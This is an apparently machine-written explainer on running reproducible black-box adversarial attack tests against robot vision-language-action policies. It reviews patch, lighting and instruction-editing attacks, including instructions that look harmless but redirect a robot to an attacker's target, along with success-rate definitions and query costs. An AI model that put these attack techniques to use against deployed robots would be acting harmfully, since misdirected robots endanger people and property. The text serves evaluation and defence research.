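# Black-box attack tests on robot policies: how to run them reproducibly and what they show

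## Robot policies, black-box attacks and the claims an evaluation can make

A robot policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings and its instruction into movements. In a black-box attack, someone who can supply inputs and watch the resulting actions, but has no access to the network's weights, tries to make the policy fail. Researchers run such attacks as tests, mostly in simulation, to find out how easily a small change to a camera image, an instruction or a scene can make the robot fail a task. They usually report the share of tasks the policy completes with and without the attack. How much we can conclude from these results depends on the policy, the simulator and what the attacker could do. It also depends on the way each of the robot's decisions changes the input to the next one, which doesn't happen with image classifiers.

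### The closed loop

A policy usually runs in a closed loop instead of planning a whole task and then carrying it out. It receives an observation (camera images and the positions of the robot's joints) and outputs an action. The robot moves, the cameras record the changed scene, and the policy runs again.

Many current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions computed from one observation. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts 50 steps at a time. The robot executes 15 or 25 of them, then switches to a new prediction. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so each prediction drives the arm for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

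Suppose an altered image makes the gripper move two centimetres too far to the left. The next image shows the gripper to the left of the cup, and if the training data covered such positions, the policy will probably move it back. The task then succeeds but takes slightly longer. But the gripper might instead tip the cup over. The policy then has to act on a scene unlike its training data, where its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the errors compound.

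In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of these happens. They pasted an adversarial patch, a small square of pixels optimised to disturb the policy's actions, into the camera images of a simulated arm. Then they removed it and let the policy try to finish the task. On one set of ten tasks, 93.5% of episodes still succeeded when they removed the patch one chunk after it began to affect the actions. Only 39.3% succeeded when they removed it after five chunks, or two seconds of movement. On a second set, with longer tasks, 36.2% succeeded after five chunks.

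The size of the errors does not explain this. When Wu and colleagues added random errors of the same size to the actions, 89.9% of the longer tasks still succeeded after five chunks. The direction of the errors does not fully explain it either. Random errors partly cancel out, while the patch's errors mostly pointed the same way from one chunk to the next, but with equally large errors in one fixed direction, 87.0% still succeeded. The researchers do not explain the mechanism. No object left the workspace in the failed episodes, all of which ran out of steps.

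An attack can change a policy's output without making the task fail, so a tester who measures only how far the actions moved can rank attacks wrongly. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures. One attack moved the arm's position commands by 14.5% of the largest possible deviation, and the policy failed 89.7% of tasks. Another moved them by only 11.4%, and the policy failed 99.5%. The failure rate also depends on which command the attack disturbs. With no attack, the policy failed 23.5% of tasks. Forcing any one of the three position commands to zero raised the failure rate above 99%. Forcing one of the rotation commands to zero raised it only to 67.6%, because many of the tasks hardly depend on that rotation.

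The same gap affects attacks meant to make the robot perform a different task chosen by the attacker. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, compared image changes tuned on recorded observations with one tuned on the states the robot reached under attack. In their worked example, three changes tuned on recordings matched the desired actions on those recordings more closely than the change tuned on live runs, but all three failed once the robot ran, while the live-tuned change succeeded. The example covers a single scene, but the reason for the failures is general: the attack itself takes the robot into states that the recordings do not contain.

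Runs without an attack also deviate, because simulators and policies can both involve randomness. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models, therefore attributes to the attack only the deviation beyond that in the unattacked run.

### VLAs and the simulators that test them

Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers typically start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

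OpenVLA is an open-source robot policy and the most common target in the attack literature. It controls a single arm through seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks a bin, much as a language model picks the next word. As Wang and colleagues point out, shifting the model's choice by one bin has almost no physical effect because neighbouring bins are so close together.

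π0.7 is a newer VLA, with about five billion parameters, that generates continuous actions instead of choosing bins. It can fold laundry and operate an espresso machine without extra training for those tasks. Google DeepMind's newest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced on 10 November 2026. It runs on the humanoid Apollo 2 and on the Franka Duo, a platform with two-finger grippers. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Apollo 2 robots running the model sorted parts into trays on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

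Testing on hardware is slow and can break things, so most evaluations use a simulator. *RoboScope Kit* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine. The benchmark fixes the task and initial state for each episode. The software then repeatedly renders an observation, gets an action from the policy and advances the simulated physics, until the policy completes the task or the episode reaches its step limit. The score is usually the fraction of episodes that succeed.

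Three names recur:

- LIBERO is a set of tasks for one arm. It supplies two camera images, 16 numbers describing the arm's state and an instruction, and it expects seven numbers that say how to move the hand from where it is now. Attack papers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (some papers write LIBERO-10 for the last).
- RoboTwin is a set of tasks for two arms. It supplies three camera images and the state of both arms, and it expects 14 numbers that give the joint and gripper positions to reach.
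- MuJoCo is a general-purpose physics engine, the component that computes how bodies move and collide. LIBERO runs on it, while RoboTwin runs on a different engine, SAPIEN. Researchers also use MuJoCo directly for general control problems, such as making a simulated figure walk.

These conventions are easy to confuse because the same number, 0.1, can mean "move 0.1 further" or "go to position 0.1". Software that mixes them up will make a good policy fail. If the mistake is only in the code that handles attacked runs, the result looks exactly like a successful attack.

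### White-box, black-box and what a query is

A white-box attacker can look inside the policy. The most useful information there is the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that most increases the error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) separates white-box from black-box attacks by which policy outputs the attacker can use. A white-box attacker has differentiable outputs, such as the raw scores the network assigns to each possible action, while a black-box attacker gets only the finished action sequence that the robot would execute. *AdvNav* (2026), on robots that navigate by written directions, likewise gives the black-box attacker no gradients, only observable inputs and outputs. Such an attacker has to try changes, compare the results and keep the better ones.

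Each use of the target in such a search is a query, but a use can be either one policy call or one rollout. A rollout, or episode, is one attempt at the task from a starting state to success, failure or the step limit. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked policies from a family that learns to predict future images as well as actions. Every time the robot needed a new action chunk, their attack called the policy 17 times, once on the clean image and 16 times on altered ones. If an episode needs 20 chunks, the attacker makes 340 policy calls but uses only one rollout. That episode could be reported as 340 queries or as one, so a query count is hard to interpret without its unit.

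A stub policy is a simple policy, with scripted or random behaviour, that replaces the real model while someone tests the evaluation software. This software, called the harness, runs the attack, the policy and the simulator, counts the queries and scores the outcome.

### A short history

Adversarial attacks began with image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier assign it the wrong label. Later work removed the need for gradients, and other work used printed patches and altered physical objects to fool classifiers through a camera.

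Researchers next attacked policies trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. Wu and colleagues cite *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, which Huang, Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, as an example. Such attacks exploit the way a policy's actions affect its later observations.

Attacks on VLAs date from late 2024. Wang and colleagues built white-box patches against OpenVLA that raised its failure rate to 100% in simulation and succeeded just over 43% of the time on a real arm. During 2025, other groups attacked through the wording of the instruction or with images that made the robot freeze. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, then ran the existing attacks side by side and noted that most had been tested only on OpenVLA in simulation. BadWAM followed in July 2026 with a black-box attack and an explicit query count. By November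 2026, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) listed seven patch attacks that each left OpenVLA completing between 0% and 10% of LIBERO tasks. Its proposed defence raised the completion rate to between 42% and 75%.

### Four claims a result may have to support

People cite attack results in support of quite different conclusions. In rising order of strength, they are:

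1. The harness works. The altered input reaches the policy, the query counter is right and the scoring is right.
2. This policy fails in this simulator.
3. Other policies fail too.
4. A physical robot fails.

Evidence for one of these does not by itself support the next.

A run against a stub can support the first claim but not the second. A stub that outputs random actions will fail almost any manipulation task with or without an attack, and a scripted stub ignores the image. Neither has a trained vision system to attack. A stub can still expose a broken counter or a mix-up between two action conventions before anyone spends money on a real model.

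The second claim requires a trained policy, clean and attacked runs of the same tasks, and the name of the simulator. The name matters because an attack's effect can differ widely between benchmarks. In the BadWAM results, the attack reduced one model design's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1% on LIBERO, over 40 tasks with 20 trials each. On RoboTwin, with the same limit on image changes and the same number of queries, the design's success rate fell only from 92.1% to 84.4%. The two benchmarks differ in tasks, arms and physics engine, so these results don't show which difference was responsible.

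The AttackVLA comparison is a warning about the third claim. One attack reached a 100% success rate on OpenVLA and 39% on another VLA, SpatialVLA. The 39% probably overstates the attack's effect, because Li and colleagues counted every failed task as a success for this attack, including tasks the policy would have failed anyway. For a different experiment in the same study, they retrained copies of SpatialVLA, which failed between 39% and 43% of LIBERO tasks with no attack present. These copies are not a proper baseline for the original model, but their failure rates leave open the possibility that the attack had no effect on SpatialVLA.

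The fourth claim adds lighting, camera angle, printing and real contact forces, and changes what the attacker must be able to do. The BadWAM attacker intercepts the camera image inside the computer and replaces it before the policy receives it. Li and colleagues say they do not claim the same changes would work as physical patterns, and they ran nothing on hardware because they could not bound what a robot might do when deliberately made to fail. Several results that Wang and colleagues report under the heading "Physical" come from a simulator. The researchers made those patches from real-robot recordings, then tested them on simulated LIBERO tasks. Their real-arm trials are a separate experiment.

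The fourth claim does not imply the third, either. If a printed patch stops one arm running one policy, that is strong evidence about that arm and that policy, but it does not show whether the patch would work on another model.

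## Fixing what the attacker may see and change, and what counts as success

A tester can make almost any policy look fragile by giving the attacker more information, allowing larger changes or counting more outcomes as successes. The tester should therefore write these choices down before the first run, when nobody knows which will produce the most impressive result. The choices vary between published papers, and the same label often refers to different ones.

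### What the attacker sees

An attacker who lacks the policy's weights may still learn a lot or very little from each attempt. The usual possibilities, from most informative to least, are:

- The score the policy assigns to each possible action. The attacker can tell that a change has made the correct action less likely even when the policy still chooses it.
- The actions alone.
- A success signal, which is one yes or no per rollout.
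- The robot's movement, watched from outside. The attacker has to work out from this what the robot was doing and whether it succeeded.

If an altered image shifts the gripper by a centimetre but the robot still finishes the task, an attacker who sees the policy's actions can measure the shift and try to enlarge it. An attacker who is told only whether the task succeeded has to run a whole rollout and still cannot tell this change from one that did nothing.

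In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) let a black-box attacker see actions, trajectories or "scalar scores", but not gradients or embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the network). An attacker who reads scores could therefore be black-box in their study and white-box in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Some of the attacks labelled black-box in *When Alignment Fails* use no outputs and no search. They add random noise to the camera image or attach a fixed string to the instruction.

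### A "model-agnostic" attack that needs the encoder

The label "model-agnostic" is even easier to misread. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to its own Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). EDPA targets the encoder, the part of a VLA that turns the camera image into embeddings for the language model. It adjusts the pixels of a patch to move the image's embeddings away from those of the clean image and to change how they match the embeddings of the instruction's words. The adjustments follow the gradient through the encoder for up to 50,000 steps.

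EDPA does not use the language model behind the encoder, the format of the actions or the type of robot arm. It is model-agnostic in that sense, and Xu and colleagues used the same method on three policies. But their table of requirements includes the encoder's parameters, so EDPA is not black-box under the definition in *When Alignment Fails*. "Partial white-box" would be a fairer description.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* groups EDPA with transfer attacks, which build a patch on a model the attacker owns and use it on another. The published EDPA results don't show whether the patches transfer this way, because Xu and colleagues made the patches for each policy on that policy's own encoder. An outsider might be able to get a closed policy's encoder if the developers had started from a public one and left it unchanged. That would not be enough to run EDPA as published, because what Xu and colleagues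 call the encoder includes the layer that converts image features into the language model's input, and developers normally train that layer for their own model.

With this access, the attack raised OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO from 25.3% to 100%. It raised the rate from 2.8% to 64.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained variant, and from 14.7% to 46.1% for π0, an earlier relative of π0.7. Xu and colleagues describe the rise for OpenVLA as "74.7%", but the rate rose by 74.7 percentage points and almost quadrupled. A patch of random noise, their control condition, accounted for 21 of those points.

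### What the attacker may change, and by how much

To alter pixels directly, the attacker has to intercept the camera's images before they reach the policy, whereas altering the scene requires only access to the room. *TRAP*, for example, uses a pattern that can be a tablecloth, and its real-world test used a version printed on paper.

The limit must suit what the attacker changes. For pixels, it is usually a cap on the change to any one pixel or on the size of a patch. EDPA's patches are 50 by 50 pixels in 224-by-224 images, about 5% of the area. The tester should also say where patches and objects may be placed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch may sometimes cover an important object. If it hides a cup the robot must pick up, the robot may fail whatever the patch looks like.

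A test of instruction attacks needs a rule about changes in meaning as well as a limit on the number of changed characters. Changing four of the 25 characters in "Put the bowl on the stove" turns "stove" into "plate", and a robot that then puts the bowl on the plate has followed its instruction correctly. One of the black-box attacks in *When Alignment Fails* has the same problem because it adds a directive to disregard the original command. Yan and colleagues report an average failure rate of 71.3% for this attack, but in some of those failures the robot may have been obeying the added directive.

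### One episode or many, and the power to start again

A universal attack is a single change intended to work on many images or episodes, such as an EDPA patch. A per-episode attack is tailored to one starting state, and each of BadWAM's image changes is tailored to only one action chunk. Success rates for universal and per-episode attacks are not comparable, because a per-episode attacker runs a new search for every episode. For a universal attack, the tester should keep some tasks or starting states out of the search and measure success on those.

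Per-episode attacks often assume that the attacker can return the world to the same starting state and try again, though papers rarely state this. In a simulator this is easy. The attacker can try a hundred candidates from the same state, with the same random seed, and read from the simulator whether each one worked.

An attacker facing a deployed robot can't replay an episode. The first attempt moves the bowl, perhaps onto the floor, and the owner may notice the second attempt. The attacker also gets no success signal from the simulator and cannot choose the random seed. A success rate from replayed episodes therefore measures how often a harmful change exists, not how often an outsider would find one. This is useful to a developer who wants to know the worst case.

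Being able to query the policy without the robot acting on its output is separate from being able to reset the robot. BadWAM needs such queries but no resets, because it compares its altered images while the robot waits. An attacker with a copy of the policy and a simulation of the room could do both, but would then have to show that the attack still works on the real robot.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

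The simplest goal is task failure, which means that the robot does not finish within the step limit. In targeted redirection, the robot must produce a different outcome that the attacker chose in advance. A constraint violation means that the robot breaks a rule, such as a limit on force or speed, whether or not it finishes the task. The attacker may also only want the robot to take longer. The goals of SABER, a black-box attack that edits instructions, include all of these except redirection.

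An attack that slows a robot enough also makes it fail, because the rollout reaches the step limit. Yan and colleagues stop every rollout after 200 steps, so a robot that needs 210 steps under attack fails, although with a limit of 300 it would count as a slow success. The tester should state the limit and measure delay only on episodes that succeed both with and without the attack.

Constraint violations need to be measured separately because a robot can complete its task while violating a constraint, for example by handing over a cup with crushing force. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 kinds of harm, including excessive force, unsafe motion and collisions with people. The list is based partly on ISO safety standards for industrial robots. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the model's output meets the harmful goal, even if no robot moves, and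 this is weaker evidence than a violation during a rollout.

The choice of goal can also decide which attack looks better. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested its attack on two additional LIBERO tasks. The attack had a consistent advantage in displacing the end point of the policy's actions, but its advantage in causing task failure depended on the task and the attacker's budget.

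### Redirecting a robot through its instruction

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter goal than making the robot fail in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their attacker supplies one instruction before the episode starts and controls nothing else. The instruction must still read as the original command but make the robot do a different task. For example, it must read as a command to put a bowl on the stove, but the robot must put the bowl on the plate.

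Each candidate instruction has to pass four checks:

- It differs from the original by at most 12 character insertions, deletions or substitutions.
- It is readable, with no invisible characters or junk words.
- It does not name the attacker's target, use a synonym for it or contain language that corrects or overrides the command.
- It still expresses the original command. After spelling correction, a parser must find the same verb, object, relation and destination. The original must also be the closest match in a list of known commands, and a language model acting as judge must agree with at least 80% confidence.

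The attack succeeds only if the instruction passes all four, the object ends up at the attacker's target and the original task fails.

To score a candidate instruction, the software queries the policy on a given camera image with the original instruction, one that openly names the target, and the candidate. The candidate scores well if the policy's actions resemble those for the open instruction more than those for the original. In each of up to eight rounds, the software generates up to 512 candidates, discards those that fail the checks, scores the rest and runs up to 16 of them in full. It then adds images from some of those runs to the set it uses for scoring.

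This last step lets the search evaluate candidates on the states that attacks produce. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the full method succeeded against the policy π0.5 in 95.1% of cases. Without the added images it succeeded in 79.3%, and random edits that passed the checks succeeded in 11.7%.

A bound in the paper helps to explain why those states matter. Number the decisions from 0, and let $e_k$ be the difference, at decision $k$, between the actions under the attack instruction and under the open one, both evaluated at the state the attack has reached. After $K$ decisions, the distance $d$ between the two final states satisfies

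$$d \le c\left(e_{K-1} + a\,e_{K-2} + a^2 e_{K-3} + \dots + a^{K-1} e_0\right)$$

The constant $c$ limits how strongly a difference in actions changes the next state, and $a$ limits how fast an existing difference in state grows from one decision to the next. If $a$ is above 1, the bound gives the most weight to early differences in action. The proof assumes that small differences in action have proportionately small effects. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the robot makes or breaks contact with an object, so the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee.

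The simulation tests covered nine policies on the four LIBERO suites. The attack's success rate ranged from 82.8% for VLA-0, which writes its actions as text, to 97.5% for π0.5, and exceeded 90% for seven of the policies. The successful instructions differed from the originals by about 3.4 characters on average. Almost all the failures were redirections. For example, OpenVLA failed the original task in 94.6% of cases, and the attack met the full definition of success in 91.8% of cases.

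Puthumanaillam and colleagues calculate these percentages using only pairs of episode and target in which the policy completes the original task when asked, and also reaches the target when asked openly. This is reasonable, because a policy that cannot do the target task is a poor test of redirection. But OpenVLA reached the openly named target in only 69.4% of pairs, so the attack redirected at most about 64% of all pairs. For π0.5, the more capable policy, it redirected at most about 90%.

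The attacker in these simulations also had a lot of access. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say the method needs only queries, but one of their ways of proposing candidates uses gradients where the policy provides them, and the reported success rates don't separate out those candidates. The search reads the simulator's internal state to check outcomes, and it replays one fixed episode throughout. Four of the nine policies produce actions partly at random, and the researchers judged success for these on a single rollout with a fixed seed. The results therefore show that harmless-looking instructions can redirect most eligible episodes, but not whether the same instructions would work from another starting state or with another seed.

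The search reportedly takes 41.6 queries per success for π0.5 on the Goal suite, which is hard to believe under a rule that counts every policy call, including preliminary checks. π0.5 needs one call for every five steps, so two preliminary rollouts of, say, 100 steps each would take 40 calls. Labelling the resulting images for scoring would take another 240. The figure may count a unit larger than a policy call.

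For the hardware test, the researchers used the SO-100, a tabletop arm, with three policies they had retrained on 20 tasks. They searched for attack instructions on the robot itself, with a person resetting the objects between attempts, and ran 15 trials per task and condition. The resets deliberately shifted objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to about 15 degrees, so the hardware test shows better than the simulations whether an instruction keeps working when the objects' starting positions vary.

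They give the hardware success rates only in a bar chart, and write that success on the original task "collapses", which describes task failure. They also labelled whether the arm reached the attacker's target, but they give no rate for this in the text.

The attack depends on an interface that accepts free text. Replacing each instruction with the closest one from an approved list, and letting the attacker search again, reduced the attack's success rate against π0.5 on the Goal suite from 95.1% to 7.4%. Spelling correction reduced it to 31.8%. Even 7.4% is puzzlingly high, because the fourth check should admit only instructions whose closest match is the original command.

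### Four success rates from one set of results

Papers also differ in how they calculate an attack success rate (ASR) for plain task failure. Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes once clean and once under attack, with the same tasks and seeds. The policy succeeds in 90 clean runs and 60 attacked ones. It succeeds both times in 55 episodes, only in the clean run in 35, only under attack in 5, and neither time in 5.

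| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 90% − 60% | How many more episodes in every hundred fail under attack? |
| 33% | 30 ÷ 90 | What share of the policy's normal success rate disappears? |
| 39% | 35 ÷ 90 | Of the episodes that succeed without an attack, what share fail with one? |
| 40% | 40 ÷ 100 | How often does the policy fail while under attack? |

The 40% figure is the raw failure rate, so it includes five episodes that the policy also failed without the attack. On this definition, the attack success rate (ASR) can be above zero even when there is no attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* lists an ASR of 23.5% for OpenVLA with no patch. Yan and colleagues also treat the raw failure rate as the ASR, but their results table has no row for the unattacked policy. Their ASR for one type of image noise was 14.3% on the Spatial suite, and Xu and colleagues found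 that OpenVLA failed 14.1% of Spatial episodes with no attack. The noise may therefore have had no effect, although the two set-ups differ.

The 39% figure suits a tester who wants to know whether an attack can break episodes that normally work. But it ignores the five failures that became successes, which suggest that some outcomes may change by chance. If a policy succeeds at random in 90% of runs, about 10% of the clean successes will become failures even if the attack has no effect. A second clean run would show how often this happens. The 30-point and 33% figures largely avoid the problem, because random changes in the two directions cancel out on average.

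The drop in percentage points better reflects how many extra failures an attack causes. The relative drop makes it easier to compare policies with different clean success rates, but it can make a small effect look large. For example, a policy whose success rate falls from 20% to 10% has lost half its successes but only 10 percentage points.

The differences between definitions shrink as attacks get stronger. If no attacked run succeeds, the relative drop, the share of clean successes lost and the raw failure rate are all 100%. The "100% reduction" in task success that Wang and colleagues report therefore looks the same as a 100% failure rate. For a weaker attack, the reader needs to know which figure the paper used.

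None of the four figures measures redirection, which requires separately counting the episodes that end at the attacker's target. If the tester publishes the underlying counts (here 55, 35, 5 and 5), readers can calculate whichever task-failure rate they need.

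## How black-box searches work and how to count their cost

In a black-box search, the attacker repeatedly proposes a change to the image, the instruction or the scene, measures its effect, and uses the measurement to choose the next change. Most searches require the effect to be a single number, the loss, which the attacker tries to reduce. For an image classifier, the loss is usually the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A policy that outputs continuous actions has no labels, so the attacker might use the similarity between the action under attack and the clean action, or the share of rollouts that succeed. This choice largely determines how many policy calls and rollouts the search needs. Once the clean action is known, measuring similarity takes one policy call per proposed change, whereas measuring success takes at least one rollout.

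### Estimating a gradient from two evaluations

An attacker without the gradient can approximate it one input number at a time, by evaluating the loss with a pixel value raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then dividing the difference in loss by the gap between the two pixel values. For an input of $D$ numbers, this takes $2D$ evaluations (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). A 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so one gradient would take 301,056 evaluations.

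Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the numbers at once. The attacker tosses a coin for each number in the input $x$ to get a list $v$ of +1s and −1s. They then evaluate the loss $f$ twice, at $x + \delta v$ and $x - \delta v$, where $\delta$ is a small step. The estimated slope for number $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{f(x+\delta v) - f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta v_i}$$

The numerator is the same for every $i$, so two evaluations are enough to estimate the whole gradient, however large $D$ is. In an overview of SPSA, Spall calls this the method's essential feature.

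To see why it works, note that for small $\delta$ the numerator is about $2\delta$ times the sum of all the true slopes, each with the sign given by $v$. Dividing by $v_i$ has the same effect as multiplying by it, because it is +1 or −1. This gives

$$g_i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} v_i v_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. Each product $v_i v_j$ in the second term is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so that term averages to zero over many coin tosses.

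A single estimate still contains these errors, though. Their expected total squared size is $D-1$ times the squared length of the true gradient, so for a full image a single estimate points almost at right angles to the gradient. The SPSA attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) therefore averages the estimates from $n$ pairs of evaluations before each step. It then moves the image a little in the direction that reduces the loss and clips the result to the perturbation limit. Each step takes $2n$ evaluations, so 100 steps with 50 pairs each take 10,000. The method needs far fewer evaluations when the attacker controls only a few numbers, such as the position and brightness of a lamp. Researchers have also used SPSA in a robot attack that adds a textured sphere to the scene.

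Papers don't always distinguish steps from evaluations. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-sided estimate that compares $m$ altered inputs with the current one, which takes $m+1$ evaluations, but counts each step as one query. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out that an attack can use several queries to generate one candidate, so there may be fewer iterations than queries.

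### Random search

Random search does without the gradient. The attacker makes a random change, evaluates the loss, and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. Two versions are standard baselines:

- SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones and tries adding a small step in that direction. If this doesn't help, it tries subtracting the step. An update therefore costs one or two evaluations.
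- Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels, and the squares vary in size and colour. Each proposal costs one evaluation.

The number of queries per update doesn't show which method needs fewer queries overall, because many proposals fail. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran Square Attack and SimBA on the image classifier Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The median successful search took 31 queries with Square Attack and 1,021 with SimBA. Against a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, Square Attack's median rose to 102. Krone and colleagues attribute this to its starting pattern, which its designers had optimised for older, convolutional networks. Many VLAs use vision transformers, so query counts from the older classifiers are a poor guide to robot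 attacks.

On a robot, an attacker who tailors the image to each decision has to repeat the search every time the policy runs.

### Evolutionary search

In each round, the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES) draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the parameters, evaluates them and ranks them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and widens or narrows the distribution in different directions according to where those candidates lay. Each update requires one evaluation per candidate.

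*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses CMA-ES to look for ordinary physical conditions that make VLAs fail. It searches separately over the rotation of an important object (three angles), a light (two coordinates, a radius and an intensity) and the position on the table of an everyday image, such as a barcode (two coordinates). The image itself stays the same, unlike in attacks that optimise the pixels of a patch.

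Their objective rewards a candidate for making the policy's actions differ more from those in the clean run, and adds a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus is necessary because a robot can often complete a task with different actions. But a failure can't be confirmed until the rollout ends, so each candidate needs at least one full rollout. At one rollout per candidate, a search with 50 rounds of 10 candidates takes 500 rollouts, or fewer if it stops early.

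The table shows average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. In each pair, the first figure is for randomly chosen conditions and the second for optimised ones.

| Policy | No change | Object rotation | Lighting | Image position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% → 88% | 12.5% → 34.5% | 14.3% → 63.8% |
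| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

Lighting changes hardly affected π0.5, even when optimised, but optimised rotations made it fail most tasks. These failures seem to cluster around particular orientations. On the Spatial suite, the optimised distribution of rotations produced a 98% failure rate for π0.5. When Liu and colleagues made the distribution ten times as wide, the rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations.

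The rotation failures are hard to attribute to perception. The search could turn objects to any orientation, including knocked over, and some orientations may be hard to grasp for any policy with that gripper. The failure rate doesn't show whether the policy misjudged a tipped cup or the gripper couldn't pick it up. The lighting results don't have this problem, since light doesn't change what the gripper can do.

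### Learned attackers

Most of the work for a learned attacker comes in advance, when its designers train a model to produce attacks. The trained model then needs few or no queries for each new attack.

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model against policies that control simulated figures in MuJoCo from camera images. Its critic network predicts how much reward the policy will collect after seeing an altered image. Because the attacker owns the critic, it can use the critic's gradients to train a second network, the generator, to make image changes that lead to low predicted reward. A third network pushes the changes to look natural. After training, the generator alters each new image without querying the policy.

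The attack reduced the policy's average reward on the Cheetah Run task from 859 to 1.6. With the same limit on pixel changes, SimBA reduced it to 52 and Square Attack to 183. But this attack requires access to rewards during training, which a simulator supplies and a deployed robot usually doesn't.

Training took 160,000 simulator steps and 800,000 policy calls. The figures differ because SEBA includes a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward. The world model generated four synthetic steps for each real one, and the attacker had to call the policy to get its action on the synthetic images too. When Huang and colleagues removed the world model, training took 800,000 simulator steps and the same number of policy calls. The world model therefore saves simulator time but doesn't help an attacker whose policy calls are limited.

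In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit instructions using tools that change characters, replace words and add clauses. For each instruction, the model may use the tools at most four times and change at most 200 characters. They trained a separate attacker for each of three goals: task failure, longer action sequences and constraint violations. Training used reinforcement learning with rollouts of π0.5 on 28 LIBERO tasks. They then tested the attackers on 12 other tasks, with five episodes of each.

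The six target policies were π0, π0.5, GR00T-N1.5, X-VLA, InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA. Their average success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.3%, with drops ranging from 15 points for GR00T-N1.5 to 26.7 for π0. The attackers trained for the other two goals lengthened action sequences by 55% and raised constraint violations by 33% on average.

Most of the extra task failures came from the Goal suite, where success fell from 100% to 51.1%. On Spatial and Object it fell by only 8.9 points. Goal tasks share the same objects and differ in what the robot should do with them, so changing one word can produce a different valid task. SABER's training doesn't penalise changes in meaning, so in some of the "failures" the robot may again have obeyed an altered command. Each policy also had only 15 episodes per suite, so each of the 6.7-point drops that recur in the results is a single episode.

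### Why noisy rollouts mislead a search

All these methods depend on comparing candidates, and rollouts make comparisons unreliable. Suppose the current attack makes the policy fail 10% of the time and a new candidate makes it fail 20% of the time. The attacker runs one rollout of each. If the outcomes are independent, there are four possibilities:

- Both succeed: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.
- Both fail: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
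- Only the new candidate's rollout fails: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.
- Only the current attack's rollout fails: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

The comparison is a tie 74% of the time and ranks the worse candidate higher 8% of the time, so a random search that accepts only strict improvements would reject the better candidate in 82% of comparisons. If it also accepted ties, it would move to the better candidate more often, but it would also accept useless candidates.

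More rollouts per candidate help, but slowly:

| Rollouts of each | Better candidate ahead | Tie | Worse candidate ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 21% | 16% |
| 50 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

With ten rollouts of each candidate, the comparison favors the wrong one more often than with a single rollout, because many comparisons that would have tied now favor one candidate, and some favor the wrong one. Identifying the right candidate 90% of the time takes 50 rollouts of each. A search with 500 candidates, like the largest in Eva-VLA, would then need 25,000 rollouts, or about 17 days at one minute each.

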